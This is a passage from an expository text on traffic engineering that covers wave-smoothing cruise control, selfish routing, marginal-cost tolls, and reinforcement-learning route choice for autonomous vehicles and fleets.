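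Engineers know how to design for stability. *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026) simulates an aggressive driving cycle for a line of cooperative cars, which exchange data. Disturbances grew at a time gap of 0.2 seconds but not at gaps above 0.4 seconds. The 2018 cars all kept gaps longer than 0.4 seconds. *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees* (2026) treats both safety and string stability as design requirements.

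### One smooth driver on a ring

Human drivers produce the same waves. Physicists in Japan showed this by asking people to drive in a circle, where stop-and-go traffic appeared without a junction, lane change or accident. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment to test whether a single car could remove the wave.

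The experiments used a circular track 260 metres round with 21 or 22 cars. The team told the drivers to follow safely but to catch up whenever a gap opened. A wave appeared in every run after one to three minutes, and the team then changed how one car drove, so that it aimed to drive at the average speed of the traffic. Such a car covers the same distance in the same time as one that speeds up and stops, but it lets a gap open when the car ahead accelerates and lets the gap shrink when that car brakes.

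In the first run, an observer chose a speed and software held it, slowing only when safety required it. In the second, a trained human driver did the same using the speedometer. In the third, software estimated the right speed from the car's average speed over the previous 38 seconds, roughly one lap. The table compares the period when the wave had formed with the best period under control.

| Smoothing car | Spread of speeds | Fuel use, all cars | Hard braking | Traffic flow |
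|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, chosen speed | −81% | −42.5% | −99% | +14% |
| Trained human driver | −50% | −22% | −76% | +10% |
| Software, own average speed | −55% | −28% | −74% | −2.5% |

The human driver's result suggests that the objective matters more than the automation. The speed setting also matters. In the first run, 7.5 metres per second worked best. At 8 metres per second, the controlled car was set to go faster than the traffic, so it caught up, had to brake, and set off a wave again.

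These are large effects, but they come from one run of each method, with drivers who could not overtake and were told to close gaps. A car also benefits unusually strongly from smoothing traffic on a ring, because a stop-and-go wave travels backwards and returns to the car that failed to stop it. On a highway, the wave moves away from that car and affects the drivers behind. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) proposes giving a connected car information about the vehicles behind it, so that it can respond to their movements as well as to the traffic ahead.

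### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

Researchers from the ring experiment joined others in a project called CIRCLES. During one week in November 2022, they put 100 controlled cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, a highway that carries more than 150,000 vehicles a day. The cars were three ordinary models from Nissan, Cadillac and Toyota. People steered, while added electronics operated the cruise control. According to Roads & Bridges' *I-24 Traffic Experiment Utilizes Technology to Study Traffic Jams*, 150 drivers spent 2,500 hours at the wheel that week.

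The control system had two layers. A central computer set a target speed for each stretch of road, using speeds from the test cars and from a commercial traffic service whose data were usually three to five minutes old. A controller in each car then combined that target with measurements from the car's own sensors. Lee and colleagues note that commercial cruise control concentrates on safety and driver comfort. CIRCLES instead aimed to reduce the fuel use of all the traffic.

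Some of the in-car controllers were neural networks trained by trial and error. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward for a version that sets the car's acceleration directly. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$r=-c_1\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}E_i-c_2a^2-c_3\,g-c_4\frac{h}{v}$$

$E_i$ is the rate at which car $i$ uses fuel. Car 1 is the controlled car and the others are the 24 human-driven cars behind it, so $n=25$. The second term penalises the controlled car's acceleration $a$. In the third term, $g$ is 1 when the gap is outside set limits and 0 otherwise. The last term, in which $h$ is the gap and $v$ is the car's speed, discourages long gaps within those limits.

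The controlled car's own fuel is a twenty-fifth of the first term. In terms of social value orientation, this is an angle of 45 degrees towards each follower, at least for fuel. The gap terms are included because a car could otherwise save energy by stopping or staying far behind the car ahead, much as the simulated car in Pan and colleagues' paper learned to wait on the ramp.

The car cannot observe the 24 cars its reward covers. The simulator supplies their fuel use during training, and on the road the controller relies on what it has learned about how its driving affects them. The training also gives later effects more weight than many of the rewards described earlier do. An effect 50 seconds in the future keeps about 95% of its weight.

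Learning from ordinary drivers would not have worked as well. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) points out that human drivers often cause the waves in dense traffic, so a network that imitates them would learn to make waves too. When the team tried imitation, they had the network copy a wave-smoothing controller instead.

For the road test, the team chose a related learned controller that adjusts the speed and gap settings of the car's existing cruise control. It combined one network for low speeds with another for high speeds, because the low-speed network drove too slowly in free-flowing traffic. In simulations where 4% of the cars were controlled, that network cut fuel use in free-flowing traffic by 25 to 29%, but it did so by driving 28 to 34% slower. The combined controller left free-flowing traffic almost unchanged, and in stop-and-go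 waves it cut fuel use by 17 to 23% while lowering average speed by about 2%.

Lichtlé and colleagues tested their version on six recorded drives along the same highway, with 200 simulated vehicles. With 4% of vehicles controlled and lane changes allowed, average miles per gallon rose by 6% to 15%. The gain was largest on the drive with the strongest waves, where traffic flow fell by 5%. Most of the gain in miles per gallon did not depend on the central computer. On that same drive without lane changes, the gain was 20% with the computer's speed targets and 17% without them.

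### What the cameras recorded

*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports a measurement in open traffic of one of the 100 cars, a Toyota that ran a hand-designed controller rather than a learned one. On 16 November, the Toyota met a stop-and-go wave in the third of four lanes, and 276 roadside cameras tracked every vehicle nearby.

For part of the wave, the Toyota and the cars behind it drove steadily while the cars ahead stopped and started. Speed variance was 19.6 m²/s² for vehicles up to 1,400 metres ahead and 52% lower, at 9.4 m²/s², for those up to 400 metres behind. The same wave passed straight through a lane with no controlled car.

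The effect faded with distance, and oscillations reappeared about 600 metres back. When Hayat and colleagues counted all vehicles up to 1,000 metres behind, the reduction was 22%, and at 1,400 metres there was none.

Stern and colleagues report standard deviations for the ring, which have to be squared to compare them with the highway variance. On the ring, variance fell by 75 to 96%. On the highway, it was 74% lower in the 200 metres behind the car than in the 200 metres ahead. So the effect close to the car was similar to the low end of the ring results, and it faded over the next kilometre as human drivers rebuilt the wave.

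This is good evidence that the mechanism works outside a test track, but it comes from one wave on one morning, and the fuel saving is inferred from measurements of speed. It does not confirm the savings of 17 to 23% in the simulations, or the project's target, which the US Department of Energy lists as at least 10% in stop-and-go traffic. The result also gives some idea of how many controlled cars a road would need. Six hundred metres of one congested lane holds perhaps 30 cars. If that is the typical reach, about one car in 30, in every lane, would have to be controlled to keep the waves down. Roads & Bridges reported project leaders as saying that one car could improve the flow for 100 cars around it, while Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) gave a figure of up to 20.

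### Who pays for smoother traffic

The cars behind a smoothing car brake less and use less fuel, without any new equipment. People who live beside the road may also benefit. The ring-road project's summary, *Taming Phantom Traffic Jams*, estimates from emissions models that removing the wave could cut nitrogen oxides by up to 70%.

The smoothing car saves fuel too, but it also loses time that the others don't. It keeps a longer gap than the drivers around it. Lichtlé and colleagues allow up to 120 metres or six seconds, whichever is longer, and other drivers move into gaps like these. In a lane that carries 2,000 vehicles an hour, cars pass 1.8 seconds apart, so ten cut-ins would delay the car by about 18 seconds.

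That loss is small, though it may not feel small to passengers who watch ten cars pull in front of them. Cut-ins also reduce the benefit to everyone else. On one of the six recorded drives, allowing lane changes cut the fuel-economy gain from 17% to 8%. On Interstate 24, a close cut-in could switch off the Toyota's controller, and the driver then had to rebuild the gap by hand. But drivers who cut in use road space that would otherwise stay empty, and in the simulations by Lichtlé and colleagues, traffic flow was best with lane changes allowed.

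*Virtual Rings on Highways* suggests that people will have less reason to overtake a car that takes their interests into account. This seems plausible for a car that smooths a wave without slowing anyone down, but the proposal leaves lane changes to later research. A driver in a hurry may still overtake a car that leaves a 50-metre gap ahead, because they may not know or care that it is saving them fuel.

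The drivers behind did not agree to trade speed for fuel either. If average speed falls by 2%, a 30-minute journey takes about 37 seconds longer. Most people might accept that delay to use a fifth less fuel, but a bus passenger loses the time and doesn't pay for the fuel. A reward based on total fuel use does not measure this difference.

A carmaker has the same commercial problem as the robotaxi company in a merge, because a rival could offer a cruise control that keeps a shorter gap and lets fewer cars in. But smoothing traffic has little downside for the controlled car, and its owner gets a smoother ride and saves some fuel, so a modest subsidy or a string-stability requirement for all new cars might be enough to solve the problem.

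### Jams with other causes

Many traffic jams form because a crash closes a lane, two roads join, or more people want to travel at eight in the morning than the road can carry. String stability would not prevent these jams. If 2,200 vehicles an hour arrive at a point that lets 2,000 through, the queue grows by 200 vehicles every hour, however smoothly they drive. In the Temple University report, a member of the CIRCLES project says that the project's vehicles "will not eliminate congestion" but will make rides steadier and save fuel.

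Even with this objection, some of the benefit remains. String stability determines what happens to a disturbance once it has started. A merge that makes one driver brake can stop traffic further back if the line of cars is unstable, but may go unnoticed if the line is stable. Stern and colleagues describe lane changes as a common trigger for waves, and lane changes happen all the time on a busy highway.

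Controlled cars might also help at the bottleneck. *Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles*, a project researcher's account, lists this as a second aim, separate from smoothing waves. The cars would hold traffic back a little upstream so that it reaches the narrow point at a density the road can handle. In simulations by Jang and colleagues, the combined controller raised flow through a bottleneck by about 15% but saved only 3% of the fuel, nearly the reverse of its effect on waves. The camera measurement by Hayat and colleagues concerns a wave, so it does not test this result. Once a road is carrying all the traffic it can, better car-following cannot shorten the queue further, and some drivers have to travel at another time or take another road.

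## Route choice: when every vehicle takes its own fastest road

A driver who leaves a full road for an emptier one slows down the people already there. Routing software compares whole routes before the trip and picks one, which the planner then follows. If the software scores routes only by the vehicle's own travel time, its reward is local, even if the vehicle merges considerately and follows the car ahead smoothly.

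Most of the theory is about human drivers, and two small examples contain its main ideas.

### Pigou's two roads and Braess's extra one

The economist Arthur Pigou described the basic problem in 1920. In the version now common in textbooks, all drivers travel between the same two towns by either a wide road or a narrow one. The wide road always takes one hour. The narrow road takes $x$ hours when a share $x$ of the drivers uses it, so it is never slower than the wide one. At equilibrium, all drivers therefore take the narrow road, and the trip takes each of them an hour.

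If only a share $x$ took the narrow road, the average travel time would be

$$C(x)=x\cdot x+(1-x)\cdot 1=1-x+x^2$$

which is lowest at $x=\tfrac12$, where it equals three quarters of an hour. Half the drivers would still need an hour and the other half would need 30 minutes. The price of anarchy is therefore $1\div\tfrac34=\tfrac43$. Nobody is worse off at the optimum than at the equilibrium, but the optimum does not last if drivers choose for themselves. Anyone on the wide road can save almost half an hour by moving to the narrow one, and each driver who does so delays everyone already there.

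In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess found that adding a road can make every trip take longer. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, through either A or B. The road from Start to A takes $T/100$ minutes when $T$ drivers use it, and the road from A to End always takes 45 minutes. On the other route, the road from Start to B always takes 45 minutes, and the road from B to End takes $T/100$ minutes. The drivers split evenly, with 2,000 on each route, so each trip takes $20+45=65$ minutes.

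The city then opens a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. The road from Start to A takes 40 minutes with all 4,000 drivers on it, so it is always faster than the 45-minute road from Start to B. Likewise, the road from B to End is always faster than the 45-minute road from A to End. Everyone now drives from Start to A, crosses to B and continues to End, which takes $40+40=80$ minutes. A driver who went back to one of the old routes would need 85.

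The link can reduce total travel time slightly, and the total is lowest when 500 drivers take it. Their trips last 45 minutes, while the other 3,500 drivers need 67.5 minutes each. The average is 64.7 minutes, about 20 seconds less than before the link was added. In this system optimum, 3,500 drivers each lose two and a half minutes so that 500 can each save 20 minutes.

### How large the gap can be

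*How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) proved that if the travel time on every road is a linear function of its traffic, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3. The bound holds for any network, with any number of origins and destinations, and Pigou's two-road example reaches it. *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2004) calls the finding a welcome surprise, because traffic in real cities is probably closer to an equilibrium than to the optimum.

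On real roads, though, delay isn't linear. It stays low until a road is nearly full and then climbs steeply. Traffic engineers often use a formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads,

$$\ell(f)=t\left[1+0.15\left(\frac{f}{C}\right)^{4}\right]$$

where $f$ is the traffic on the road, $C$ its capacity and $t$ the travel time when it is empty. If Pigou's narrow road took $x^4$ hours instead of $x$, the equilibrium average would still be one hour, but the optimum would fall to about 28 minutes and the price of anarchy would rise to 2.15. With higher powers it grows without limit. Roughgarden and Tardos offer a different guarantee for such roads: the total travel time under selfish routing is never more than the total for twice as much traffic, optimally routed.

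These proofs do not assume a human driver, so the same equilibrium arises when software computes the quickest route for each user. Autonomous vehicles may fit the theory better than people do, since it assumes that drivers know the travel time on every route. Better information would then bring traffic closer to the equilibrium, which in Braess's network is a travel time of 80 minutes.

### Charging each driver for the delay to others

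The standard remedy is a toll. If $f$ drivers use a road and each needs $\ell(f)$, their total travel time is $f\,\ell(f)$. Adding one driver changes the total by

$$\frac{d}{df}\big[f\,\ell(f)\big]=\ell(f)+f\,\ell'(f)$$

The term $\ell(f)$ is the new driver's own travel time, and $f\,\ell'(f)$ is the extra delay that driver causes everyone else. A selfish driver compares routes by adding up $\ell(f)$ along each one. At the optimum, no shift of traffic between routes can reduce total travel time, so every route in use must have the same sum of $\ell(f)+f\,\ell'(f)$, and no unused route can have a lower one. The equilibrium condition is the same but with $\ell(f)$ alone, so a toll of $f\,\ell'(f)$ on each road, set at the optimal level of traffic, turns the optimum into an equilibrium. The argument requires $f\,\ell(f)$, the total travel time on a road, to be convex, meaning that each added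 driver raises it by at least as much as the one before.

On Pigou's narrow road, $\ell(x)=x$ and $\ell'(x)=1$, so at the optimum the toll is worth half an hour. Travel time and toll on the narrow road then add up to $\tfrac12+\tfrac12=1$ hour, the same as on the wide one, and drivers have no reason to switch. In Braess's network, the toll on each of the two congestible roads is worth 22.5 minutes. Travel time and tolls then add up to the equivalent of 90 minutes on all three routes, so no driver has a reason to switch, including the 500 on the link.

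Drivers in Pigou's example gain nothing from the toll itself. The wide road still takes an hour, and the narrow road takes half an hour plus a toll worth another half hour, so whoever collects the toll receives the whole benefit. Drivers benefit only if the city gives the money back or spends it on something they want. The calculation also assumes that everyone values time equally. If they don't, a toll worth half an hour to one driver may be worth five minutes to another, who will always take the narrow road.

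An autonomous vehicle could follow the same rule without paying anyone, by subtracting the delay it causes other vehicles from its reward. Half the vehicles in Pigou's example would then save 30 minutes, and none would lose time. Passengers on the wide road could still fairly ask why their vehicle was one of those that took the slow route.

### More road capacity, more delay

The classical theory assumes that every car takes up the same amount of road. Autonomous vehicles may be able to follow one another more closely, so a road could carry more of them. Mehr and Horowitz (2019), in *How Will the Presence of Autonomous Vehicles Affect the Equilibrium State*, show that replacing human-driven cars with autonomous ones can still increase total delay, even with the same number of trips.

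In Braess's network, suppose the link between A and B is an ordinary road that takes $T/50$ minutes. With human drivers, 1,000 of the 4,000 use it and everyone's trip takes 70 minutes. Now suppose every car becomes autonomous and the link, but no other road, can carry twice as much traffic at the same speed, so that it takes $T/100$ minutes. The extra capacity raises the number of vehicles using the link to about 1,670, which adds traffic to the other two congestible roads and lengthens every trip to 73 minutes.

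In Mehr and Horowitz's example, total delay rises by about 3% when a tenth of the vehicles become autonomous. They also construct a network in which every road gains capacity, by differing amounts, but total delay is higher when all vehicles are autonomous than when none are.

Total delay cannot rise if all the traffic shares one origin and one destination and every road gains capacity in the same proportion. The proof is short. Let $\mu$ be a road's capacity with only human drivers divided by its capacity with only autonomous vehicles. If $\mu$ is the same everywhere, an autonomous vehicle counts as a fraction $\mu$ of a human-driven car on every road. When a share $\alpha$ of $r$ vehicles is autonomous, the network behaves as if it carried only

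$$r(1-\alpha)+\mu\,\alpha\,r$$

human-driven cars. This number falls as $\alpha$ grows, and with a single origin and destination, less traffic never means a longer trip.

Real cities don't meet either condition. Gains in capacity probably differ between a motorway and a street with pedestrians, where an autonomous vehicle might need to leave more room than a human driver. People also travel between many places, which alone is enough to break the guarantee. In another example from the same paper, people make three journeys between points A, B and C. Those going from A to C can drive directly or pass through B. Only the people travelling from A to B switch to autonomous vehicles, which take up a quarter of the road space. The times below follow from the paper's parameters and are in arbitrary units.

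| Journey | Amount of traffic | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 17 | 18 | 9.5 |
| A to C | 20 | 109 | 104.75 |
| B to C | 90 | 91 | 95.25 |

Traffic on the road from A to B speeds up, so more people going to C pass through B. They add to the traffic on the road from B to C, which has by far the most users, and total travel time rises by 1.4%. Mehr and Horowitz point out that the people travelling from A to B might come from a high-income neighbourhood that gets autonomous vehicles first. These early adopters would cut their travel time almost in half, while people who had changed nothing would arrive later. However, if every road gains capacity in the same proportion and delays are linear, total delay can be at most 4/3 of what it was with only human drivers.

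### A price of anarchy without an upper bound

The 4/3 bound also fails in mixed traffic. *Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani, 2018) returns to the example of two parallel roads. One road always takes an hour, and the other takes $\zeta x$ hours, where $x$ is the amount of human-driven traffic on it. Autonomous vehicles add no delay. There is one unit of autonomous traffic and $1/\zeta$ units of human-driven traffic.

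When everyone chooses selfishly, all the vehicles take the second road. The human-driven cars slow it to exactly one hour, so the total is $1+1/\zeta$. At the optimum, the human drivers take the first road and the autonomous vehicles have the second to themselves and lose no time, so the total is only $1/\zeta$. The price of anarchy is

$$\frac{1+1/\zeta}{1/\zeta}=\zeta+1$$

The figure is 10 with one human-driven car for every nine autonomous vehicles, and 100 with one for every 99. As human drivers become rarer, each one who stays on the shared road delays the others more.

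Autonomous vehicles do not make anyone's trip longer in this example, since each trip would also take an hour if every vehicle were human-driven. The price of anarchy is high because the best possible result is now much better, while selfish routing leaves trip times unchanged. In the examples by Mehr and Horowitz, people's trips do become longer. A city could not distinguish these two situations from the price of anarchy alone.

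The example also relies on autonomous vehicles that take up no road space. Lazar and colleagues recover an upper bound by limiting $k$, the largest ratio of the space one type of vehicle needs to the space the other needs on the same road. They consider values between 1 and 4 realistic. With linear delays, the bound is 4/3 for $k=1$, 2 for $k=2$ and about 5.3 for $k=4$. When autonomous vehicles always need less space than human-driven cars, Lazar and colleagues' worst example at $k=4$ has a price of anarchy of 1.8. With the fourth-power formula and $k=3$, the bound is about 174, which is too loose to be useful to a city.

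Autonomous vehicles also complicate tolls. *Pricing Traffic Networks with Mixed Vehicle Autonomy* (Mehr and Horowitz, 2019) examines whether one toll per road, equal for all vehicles, can still minimise total delay. In the paper's example it can't, although it comes within about 1% of the optimum. If every road gains capacity in the same proportion, a marginal-cost toll that depends on the type of vehicle does reach the optimum. Since an autonomous vehicle takes up less road, its toll is the human driver's toll multiplied by $\mu$, which is one third in the example. A driver who cannot afford an autonomous vehicle would therefore pay three times as much to use the same road. This difference follows from the aim of minimising total delay, but a city council might find it hard to defend.

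### Ten vehicles that could not learn an easy route

All of this theory assumes that vehicles find their best routes. A group at Jagiellonian University in Kraków has tested whether learning software finds them. The group published the first of these experiments in February 2025 in a position paper, *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025), and later retitled it as a call for cities and machine-learning researchers to work together.

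The network has 22 drivers and two routes. Drivers on the short route have to give way to those on the longer route where the two meet. If everyone takes the short route, nobody has to give way, and the average trip takes 53.1 seconds. This is both an equilibrium and the system optimum. If everyone takes the longer route, the average trip takes 65.9 seconds, but this is also an equilibrium because a single driver who switched to the short route would have to wait for the rest.

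In a simulation, human drivers spent 200 days settling on routes before autonomous vehicles replaced some of them. Each vehicle's reward was its own negative travel time, so it had the same objective as the human it replaced. A single autonomous vehicle quickly found the right route with every algorithm tested. When ten vehicles learned at the same time, they mostly did not, even though the 12 remaining humans never changed their routes.

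Five of seven standard algorithms failed: QMIX, VDN, IQL, MASAC and ISAC. After thousands of simulated days, vehicles trained with them were still choosing almost at random. In runs that started from the optimum, these vehicles' trips averaged 68 to 72 seconds, and human drivers' trips averaged 66 to 72. The other two algorithms, IPPO and MAPPO, limit how much a vehicle's behaviour can change in one update. They found the short route, but only after training that would have taken years on a real road. Some algorithms began to fail with as few as four learning vehicles.

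Learning is difficult because each vehicle learns while the others are still experimenting. If a vehicle tries the short route on a day when several others happen to try the longer one, it has to wait for them, and its bad result reflects their choices as much as its own. QMIX and VDN may instead have failed because they are designed for agents that share a goal.

The delay in the Kraków network comes from a failure to learn. No vehicle gains by leaving the optimum, so the vehicles' interests don't conflict there. In Pigou's example, the drivers' interests do conflict, so the result is bad even though they know the roads perfectly and each makes the best choice available. To tell the two problems apart, a designer can check whether any single vehicle would save time by leaving the optimum. If one would, better learning won't help, and the designer has to change the reward or add a toll. If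 none would, a selfish reward may be good enough once the vehicles can learn from it.

### Adding marginal cost to the reward

Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (October 2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima*, used a broader reward on the same two routes. They measured how much one vehicle delays another by running the simulation with and without that vehicle, keeping everyone else's route the same. In one case, a vehicle on the short route waited 21 seconds because of a vehicle on the priority route, and another 9.6 seconds because of one that had set off after it.

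The reward then penalised each vehicle for its own travel time and for a weighted sum of the delays it caused. The table gives average travel times in seconds after training, in simulations where the same choices always produced the same times. UCB and IDQN are two other learning algorithms.

| Algorithm | Autonomous, own time only | Autonomous, with marginal cost | Human, own time only | Human, with marginal cost |
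|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 65.7 | 57.9 | 65.1 | 51.2 |
| MAPPO | 62.0 | 57.7 | 64.4 | 51.1 |
| IDQN | 64.1 | 59.2 | 70.3 | 51.7 |

Both groups saved time with all three algorithms. The earlier experiment suggests that this happened because the marginal-cost term gave the vehicles a clearer signal, not because unselfish vehicles do better for themselves. In that experiment, selfish vehicles using MAPPO reached almost exactly the same result after much longer training, with 57.4 seconds for the vehicles and 51.2 for the human drivers. With the marginal-cost term, the vehicles reached it within a few hundred simulated days. They did about as well when the reward counted only delays to other autonomous vehicles, as the operator of a single fleet might prefer.

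Psarou and colleagues argue that the extra term leaves the equilibrium unchanged. They assume in their proof that a route that is worse for the vehicle is also worse for everyone else. This holds for their two routes but not in Pigou's example, where the narrow road is better for the driver and worse for everyone else. In a network like Pigou's, the term is useful because it changes the equilibrium.

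The delay term also passes each delay through a function that levels off at 1, so a delay of three seconds counts nearly as much as one of 21. The reward therefore roughly counts the people a vehicle delays, with little weight on how long they wait. This may make learning more stable, but on a larger network it could favour making one person wait a very long time over making two people wait briefly.

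Another test of the reward used the road network of Saint-Arnoult, a small French town, with 111 drivers, ten of them replaced by autonomous vehicles. The equilibrium there is not the optimum. Total travel time fell by five seconds out of more than 27,000, which is less than the variation between repeated runs, so the result is weak evidence either way. The ten autonomous vehicles saved seven seconds between them, nearly all of it on one vehicle's trip.

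### Larger towns

*URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the same group, shows how far the learning problem extends. It assembles 29 real road networks with realistic trips and tests four algorithms on three of them: Saint-Arnoult, the French town of Provins and the German city of Ingolstadt. Autonomous vehicles replaced 40% of the drivers and trained for 6,000 simulated days.

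QMIX was the only learned policy that beat the human drivers' earlier times, and it did so only in Saint-Arnoult, in two runs out of three. In Ingolstadt, the average trip took 4.21 minutes before autonomous vehicles were introduced. The autonomous vehicles took between 4.55 and 4.81 minutes, and vehicles that picked routes at random took 4.81. In all three places, the simple rule of taking the route that would be fastest on empty roads did better than every learned policy. Akman and colleagues report that human drivers' travel times rose in every case.

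A company would have little reason to deploy routing software that slows its own passengers, so these failures may never occur on real roads. Companies are more likely to deploy software that learns well, which the next experiment produced.

Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, went back to Ingolstadt and Provins in October 2026. Ingolstadt had 1,035 vehicles, each with four possible routes. After 300 days of human driving, about 414 of them became autonomous, trained for 10,000 simulated days with an algorithm called REINFORCE, and then drove for 100 days without further learning. The reward of vehicle $i$ was

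$$r_i=-e_i(u)-\beta\sum_{j\ne i}\big[e_j(u)-e_j(u^{-i})\big]$$

Here $u$ is the set of routes everyone takes, $e_j(u)$ is the travel time of vehicle $j$, and $u^{-i}$ is the same set of routes with vehicle $i$ removed. The sum is the vehicle's marginal cost, and $\beta$ is the weight on it, so a vehicle with $\beta=0$ is selfish.

The table shows how travel times in Ingolstadt changed compared with the period before the autonomous vehicles arrived.

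| Reward | Human-driven | Autonomous | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own time only ($\beta=0$) | +1.66% | −3.74% | −0.50% |
| With marginal cost ($\beta=0.1$) | +1.06% | −3.79% | −0.88% |

The selfish vehicles saved time for themselves, and the average over all vehicles improved slightly. Part of that saving came from slowing down the human drivers. A city that measured only average travel time would record a success, although six drivers in ten had slower trips on average. These vehicles learned well enough to reveal a real conflict of interest, whereas those in *URB* had learned badly and harmed themselves as well as others.

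The marginal-cost term removed a little over a third of the harm to human drivers. The same pattern appeared in Provins and with other shares of autonomous vehicles. The human drivers' improvement in Ingolstadt is much larger than the variation between the three runs. The autonomous vehicles' extra gain of 0.05 percentage points is far smaller than that variation, so there is little evidence that they benefit from being social. At this weight, though, helping others does not seem to have made them worse off on average.

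The effects on any one driver are small. If trips in Ingolstadt took as long as they did in *URB*, selfish routing added about four seconds to a human driver's trip, and the marginal-cost term took away one and a half. The direction of the effect matters more than its size, because the same group loses time every day and the people in that group did not choose the software.

### Why a heavier weight made things worse

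Doubling the weight to 0.2 helped human drivers by only another 0.1 percentage points. It made results worse by 1.3 points for the autonomous vehicles and by 0.5 for the whole system, which more than cancelled the improvement over selfish routing. At a weight of 0.5, the autonomous vehicles and the system did worse still. In Provins, the system got worse at a weight of 1.

This is surprising, because a weight of 1 ought to be ideal. If $T(u)$ is the total travel time of all vehicles, then at $\beta=1$ the reward simplifies to

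$$r_i=-T(u)+T(u^{-i})$$

Researchers who study groups of learning agents call this a difference reward. It is the whole group's score minus the score the group would have had without the agent. Vehicle $i$'s choice of route cannot affect $T(u^{-i})$, which is calculated without the vehicle, so it can raise its reward only by lowering everyone's total travel time. The autonomous vehicles' best joint choice, given the human drivers' routes, is therefore an equilibrium.

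So a conflict of interest can't explain why the system got worse as the weight rose towards 1. The vehicles must have learned badly or settled on a poor equilibrium. Noise is a likely cause, though the paper does not test this. Removing one car from a simulated city slightly changes the timing of many others, in ways that have little to do with the route it chose. Added up over a thousand vehicles, these changes could hide the effect of the car's route choice, and a larger weight also amplifies the noise. A weight of 200 did no harm on the two-route network, but that network had only 21 other vehicles and a limit on how much each delay could count.

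A designer therefore can't rely on theory to set the weight. The best value depends on the network and probably on the learning algorithm, so the designer has to find it by trial and error, much as designers of driving rewards tune their weights by hand.

### The cost of asking "what if this car were not here?"

Calculating each marginal cost requires another run of the simulation. In a network with about a thousand vehicles, doing this for 414 vehicles over 10,000 days takes 4.14 million extra runs. The runs are independent, so many computers can share them, but a large city would need far more runs.

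Psarou and colleagues tried to reduce the number of extra simulations by giving the marginal-cost reward only to the vehicles whose routes mattered most. They simulated 800,000 combinations of routes and ranked each vehicle by how much the total travel time varied with its choice. Giving the reward only to the top 40% preserved about two thirds of the benefit to human drivers and required about 40% fewer extra simulations, including those needed for the ranking.

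It also divided the autonomous vehicles into a social class and a selfish class. When only the top 10% had the social reward, their trips became 0.18% slower than before the change, while the selfish autonomous vehicles' trips became 4.21% faster. Some of this difference may come from the kind of trip that puts a vehicle in the top 10%. With a random 10% instead, the social vehicles' trips became 3.45% faster and the selfish ones' 3.78% faster, but human drivers gained almost nothing. The vehicles that help others most under the social reward also seem to lose the most, so their passengers would have good reason to ask for the selfish setting.

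Nobody can measure a vehicle's marginal cost directly on a real road, because that would mean repeating the same morning without that vehicle. Vehicles would have to learn their marginal costs in a simulator, or estimate them from a delay curve, as the toll formula does. Psarou and colleagues argued in the position paper that current simulators are not accurate enough for this, mainly because nobody has a good model of how people choose routes. Training on real streets would avoid that problem, but the 10,000 training days would then be days of actual commuting.

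All these experiments also keep demand fixed, so the same people make the same trips at the same times every day, even if the roads become quicker. The vehicles never change route during a trip. In *URB*, autonomous vehicles also drive exactly like human-driven ones, so the benchmark leaves out the shorter gaps that matter so much in the theory of mixed traffic.

The most doubtful assumption is that human drivers stop adapting once the autonomous vehicles arrive. In the February 2025 experiment, when the simulated drivers could respond by changing routes, IPPO and MAPPO still converged, but on the worse of the two equilibria. The human drivers' average travel time rose to between 74 and 78 seconds, compared with 53 for all drivers at the start. Drivers in a real city might instead respond in a way that undoes the harm. But in Ingolstadt the loss was about four seconds a trip, so many drivers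 might never notice it or have a reason to try another road.

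## Fleets run by one operator: a good average and an unequal wait

The autonomous vehicles in Ingolstadt each learned independently. A robotaxi company could instead choose all its vehicles' routes centrally. It would then have a reason to avoid some of the delay that separate drivers cause, because it bears the loss when one of its vehicles slows another. A company that ran every vehicle in a city and minimised their total travel time would reach the system optimum.

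With a smaller fleet, the result depends on what the operator wants. It might want short trips for its own passengers, as many customers as possible, or short trips for everyone on the road, and each aim leads to different routes.

### Five objectives for one fleet

Jamróz and Kucharski (2025), in *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games*, describe a fleet's objective with two weights. Each day, the operator sees how human drivers have divided themselves between the roads, and then assigns its own vehicles to minimise

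$$F=\lambda_H T_H+\lambda_F T_F$$

where $T_H$ is the total travel time of the human drivers and $T_F$ that of the fleet. A weight of 1 means that the operator tries to reduce that group's travel time, 0 that it ignores it, and −1 that it tries to increase it.

The table below applies these weights to a two-road example from *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling, 2025), with times scaled to minutes. Road A takes $10+20a$ minutes and road B takes $20+10b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the shares of all traffic on each road. When everyone drives independently, two thirds take road A and every trip takes 23.3 minutes. Half the drivers on each road then join a fleet, and the other half keep to their usual road.

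| Fleet | $\lambda_H$ | $\lambda_F$ | Fleet vehicles on road A | Fleet trip (min) | Human trip (min) | Average (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 22.9 | 22.5 | 22.7 |
| Social | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 23.3 | 21.7 | 22.5 |
| Altruistic | 1 | 0 | none | 26.7 | 20.0 | 23.3 |
| Competitive | −1 | 1 | 2/3 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| Malicious | −1 | 0 | all | 26.7 | 25.0 | 25.8 |

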